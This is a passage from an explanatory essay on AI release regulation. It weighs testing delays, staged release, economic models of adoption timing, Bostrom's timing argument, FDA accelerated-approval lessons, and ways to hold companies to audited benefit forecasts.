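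Each further delay also tends to prevent less harm. After the first test, there is a 1% chance that a serious fault remains. A second six-month test that found half of the remaining faults would avoid another $5 billion of harm and cost about $4.95 billion, so it would barely break even. It would probably do worse, since faults that survive one test are harder to find. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore say beforehand what it wants to learn, which results would change its decision, and when the delay will end, so that it can't keep finding reasons to wait a little longer.

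### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, set out the economic case for adopting a technology like AI slowly. Each sector of their imaginary economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. A sector should switch only when

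gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should switch.

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that had switched would be stuck with damage worth one to five times their output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. Adoption starts slowly, with 3% of sectors using the new technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40, according to their formula. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short wait gives up only a small part of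 the much larger future benefits. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. With their numbers, six months without a disaster would lower μ only from 20% to 19.6%, so their example gives little support to a short delay without testing.

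*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its model, people discover harm by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that full use brings $1 billion of benefit in each of two periods, and that there is a 28% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does $4 billion of damage per period. The expected damage is $1.12 billion per period, which exceeds the benefit, so a regulator that could never learn more should refuse release. But if one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it completely, release is worthwhile on average. The expected loss in the first period is $120 million, but there is a 72% chance of gaining $1 billion in the second. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain over both periods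 is $600 million.

If nobody can reverse adoption, full release loses $120 million in each period, and the best choice is to admit only some users. Admitting 40% of them gives a 40% chance of noticing the harm if it exists, while the other 60% can still stay away. The expected gain is about $34 million, which is small but better than refusing release.

Gans compares how fast a regulator should allow adoption when it can still learn more with how fast it should allow it if no further learning were possible. Here, an optimist is a regulator that would approve the technology on current evidence.

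| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| From time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An AI company arguing for speed can fairly cite the top left corner of this table, but it then has to show that the regulator could actually withdraw the model and that somebody is looking for the harm. Gans adds that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use, and badly when people change their behaviour in response to it. A test could therefore show whether a model helps people build a weapon, but it would be of little use for predicting whether pupils stop studying once they have it. The weapon is also the harm that nobody could reverse, so testing before release suits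 the danger in the invented case.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once. They consider a technology that nobody can scale back and a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener to take risks. The regulator caps how far the company may expand in each period, raising the cap after good news and leaving it unchanged after bad news. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The company can always expand more slowly than the cap allows, and if a company that is keener on risk chooses to hold back, society would usually want it to. This rule is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

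### The lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the cost of delay in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. If people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence, then launching it lengthens the average life whenever

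(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for the technology to become safer, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the 2.5% chance of dying during that year. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives:

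| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after a system exists but before its general release, because researchers can then test the system itself. His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The test in the invented case is this kind of pause. On his assumptions, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk of extinction to about 19%.

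The calculation counts only people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

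A company arguing against a six-month delay can count only the deaths its model would have prevented in that time, not all of the about 31 million that occur. At $10 million per statistical life, the $6.9 billion cost of delay in the invented case is equivalent to 690 deaths, and the $10 billion of avoided harm is equivalent to 1,000 deaths.

The benefit of a pause depends on how productive safety research is during it. Gan points out that a pause stops the danger from building stronger models, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as before. The 13% loss to customers in Gan's scenario allows for the possibility that research is unproductive. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan's central estimate, a 7.5-month pause for safety work would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services.

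### Staged release

*Staged release* means giving access to a growing share of users, with a check before each increase. Suppose the company in the invented case admits a small group during the six months of testing, and this keeps 30% of the benefit a full delay would forgo. The cost then falls from $6.9 billion to $4.8 billion. Some harm will occur before the testers find its cause, so suppose staging avoids $8 billion of harm, or 80% of the $10 billion a full delay would avoid. The net gain is $3.2 billion, compared with $3.1 billion for the full delay.

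That difference is too small to decide anything. If staging avoided 79% of the harm instead of 80%, waiting would be slightly better. The stronger argument for staging is how it performs when the estimates are wrong:

| Assumption | Net gain from waiting | Net gain from staging |
|---|---|---|
| The invented case | $3.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| No forecast discount, so that waiting costs $10.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
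| Only $3.5 billion of harm to avoid | −$3.4 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| $28 billion of harm to avoid | $21.1 billion | $17.6 billion |

Staged release loses less than waiting if the danger turns out to be small, but it also gains less if the danger turns out to be large. The option of staging makes the forecast discount less important, because staged release is better than immediate release whether or not the discount is applied.

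The first group would be small. With normal growth, adoption in the invented case reaches 10% of its eventual level after six months. To keep 30% of the benefit, the company would let adoption grow at 30% of that speed, reaching 3%. This group would account for about 2% of the use the model would get in the two years after an immediate release. If harm rose in proportion to use, staging would avoid about 98% of it. The invented case assumes staging avoids 80% because some kinds of harm do not need many users.

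### When one user is enough

One criminal with access to a model may be enough to plan an attack, and one agent that breaks into other computers can do damage whoever is using it. Releasing the model to a small group first gives little protection against either. Suppose 100 of a model's eventual users would misuse it. If the company picks 3% of all users at random for the first group, the chance that it includes at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Someone planning an attack will also try harder than an ordinary customer to get early access.

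Suppose staging avoids 98% of the harm that depends on wide use but none of the harm that needs only one user. The full test is better than staging if single-user harm makes up more than about a fifth of the total. If it makes up more than about half, staging is worse even than releasing the model to everybody at once, because staging gives up $4.8 billion of benefit to avoid less than $4.8 billion of harm.

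The company can reduce the problem by releasing the model first to users it has reason to trust, or by switching off the most dangerous functions until the test is over. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly suggest letting sectors where the technology could do little damage adopt it freely while the others wait until a set date. Neither of the company's methods works if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy the model and remove the restrictions.

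Staged release works better where harm rises with use. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. These treatments would be a sensible place to start because a bad choice affects one patient at a time and a doctor can usually correct it.

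Small stages can still miss rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance among the first 500. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 would be 61%. Thresholds like these are also based on the number of patients, so a company could reach them without showing that its error rate was low. It would be safer to loosen oversight only when physicians disagreed with the AI in less than a stated share of cases.

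### Approve first, confirm later

Developers left to themselves will test too little. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that can try an AI system on a small group before releasing it generally. The developer counts only the harm to itself, while society counts the harm to everyone. Both would release a nearly harmless system at once and test a very risky one first. At moderate levels of risk, the developer releases systems that society would want tested first. After a test, it also keeps selling some systems that society would withdraw.

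A tax equal to the harm would correct this in theory. But like liability law, a tax charged after the harm occurs does too little to deter harms that a company could never pay for. A tax charged in advance depends on somebody's forecast, and if the regulator adjusts the tax to the developer's beliefs, the developer has a reason to misstate them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore study a regulator that can require a test and then approve or refuse release. Being able to withdraw systems can even justify more ambitious ones, because society can try them and drop the bad ones.

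This approach is weak because companies can predict what the regulator will do. The regulator may want to announce that it will reject any system riskier than society wants, but once a company has paid to build one, approving it after a good test is better than wasting it. Companies that foresee this may build systems that are too risky. A threat to withdraw an approved product can fail in the same way if customers have come to depend on the product.

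American drug regulation shows how often an agency follows through on later checks. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA approves a medicine for a serious condition on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. As Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* explains, the manufacturer must then complete a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the drug gets full approval, and if it fails, the FDA or the manufacturer can withdraw that use of the drug.

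*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer drug uses approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had received full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still awaiting a decision. Withdrawals made up 23% of the decided cases. The median time to full approval was 3.1 years, while the uses that were withdrawn had stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years. Precision AQ (2026), a consultancy, looked beyond cancer at accelerated approvals up to 2025 and also found that more than half had become full approvals and that withdrawals were uncommon.

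Patients gained a good deal from getting drugs earlier. ICER, which assesses the value of medicines, cites an estimate in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The report also gives Merck's view that its drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under the ordinary procedure.

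The main trouble has been getting manufacturers to finish the trials. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes an analysis of 104 drugs whose confirmatory trials were incomplete in late 2022. On average, the trials were 20 months past their planned completion dates. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that full approval came nearly two years sooner when the trial had begun before the accelerated approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require this early start.

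Doctors seem to hear about negative trial results. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that use of several cancer drugs fell after such results, even though the drugs stayed on the market for other conditions.

The most useful lesson for AI is to start measuring before approval. The drug timetable would be much too slow. In the invented case, a successor replaces the model after two years, so a withdrawal that took 3.8 years would come long after most people had stopped using it.

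### Making a claimant answer for a forecast

Flyvbjerg and Bester, whose infrastructure data supplied the rail ratio, propose four reforms of cost-benefit analysis: correcting forecasts for bias, making forecasters bear some of the consequences of their errors, having independent auditors check their work, and adapting the analysis to democratic debate, where most people are not experts. The forecast discount is a version of the first. The other three require a forecast that somebody can later prove wrong.

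A figure like "$100 billion a year at full adoption" does not qualify, because it has no date. The regulator should ask for a prediction that will come due while the model is still in use. In the invented case, the company's assumptions imply that the model will produce $10 billion of value in its first year, $6 billion of it beyond what the previous model would have produced. The company could record this forecast before the decision:

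- Claim: one year after release, users will have gained $6 billion more than they would have with the previous model.
- Measure: the money value of time saved and better work, minus what users spend on the model and on checking its output.
- Comparison: similar users who still have only the previous model.
- Auditor: an outside body, which the regulator names before release.

The $6 billion counts only users' gains, on the simplifying assumption that the company charges no more than its running costs. After the 34% forecast discount, the analyst expects about $4 billion. If the auditor finds $3 billion, the outcome ratio is 0.5. Under the revision rule given earlier, one such result would raise the discount on the next claim from 34% to 36%, and several would raise it much further.

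Staged release can provide the comparison needed to check a claimed benefit. If more firms want early access than the AI company can admit, it can choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the firms still waiting. The measured benefit could be too high if the winners take customers from the waiting firms, because part of the difference would then be those firms' losses. The comparison is still much better evidence than users' own estimates of how much time they have saved.

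It makes more sense to punish companies for concealment and missing reports than for inaccurate forecasts, and to let poor accuracy reduce the weight of a company's next claim. Fines for inaccuracy would have to be enormous to deter exaggeration. Suppose a company expects its model to be worth $6.9 billion, claims $10.5 billion and thereby wins an immediate release that brings it $3 billion of extra profit. A fine of 1% of the overstatement would be $36 million. To remove the profit, the fine would have to be $3 billion, or $6 billion if auditors caught only half of such cases. Honest companies would be fined too, because even a forecast that is right on average will often turn out too high.

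Permission to release a model should lapse when the company fails to deliver the measurement, or when new evidence shows that the remaining harm outweighs the remaining benefit. A missed forecast alone shouldn't end it, because withdrawing a safe model that adds $3 billion of value instead of $6 billion would punish its users for the company's mistake. A lapse could begin by stopping the company from adding customers. Regulators are more likely to enforce that than a sudden shutdown, and it still costs the company money.

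Publishing the results lets people who had no part in the decision check the next claim. If a company tells a legislator that a delay will cost $50 billion, the legislator could look up how that company's last three forecasts turned out.

### What a company can do, and how people will cheat

A company can do most of this without waiting for a regulator. Its finance department can record the forecast before the launch meeting, and managers can receive part of their bonus a year later, once somebody has compared the forecast with the result. The launch plan can state which results would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and give someone outside the product team the authority to do it. Keeping the previous model available makes withdrawal easier because customers can go back to it. After a few launches, the company will have outcome ratios for its own products, which are a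 better guide to its next forecast than the record of railways.

Each of these devices gives someone a reason to cheat:

| Device | How a company could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded forecast | File several and later quote the closest | Allow one central estimate for each decision |
| Agreed measure | Choose something easy to increase, such as hours of use | Measure the gain to users against a comparison group |
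| Independent audit | Hire an auditor who wants repeat business | Let the regulator choose the auditor and send the company the bill |
| Expiry date | Make customers too dependent for anyone to enforce it | Stop new sales first |
| Staged release | Start with the easiest cases and the most careful users | Have auditors draw a random sample of cases |
| Publication | Report the successes and forget the rest | Require a result for every recorded forecast, including those for cancelled products |

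Managers whose bonuses depend on forecast accuracy may set low forecasts that are easy to meet. But they also have a reason to give a regulator a high forecast, because a low one weakens the case for release. The regulator can also ask for the sales forecast the company gave investors. Sales are not the same as benefits, but a company that promises society rapid adoption while telling investors to expect slow growth should have to explain the difference.

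Opponents of a release can also abuse the process, by insisting on a measure no product could satisfy or by finding a new reason for another test whenever the last one ends. The regulator should therefore record critics' forecasts of harm in the same register, with dates and measures, and publish how they turned out. A year without a disaster would not refute a warning about a 2% risk, but the register could still show whether the test found the kinds of faults the critics had predicted.
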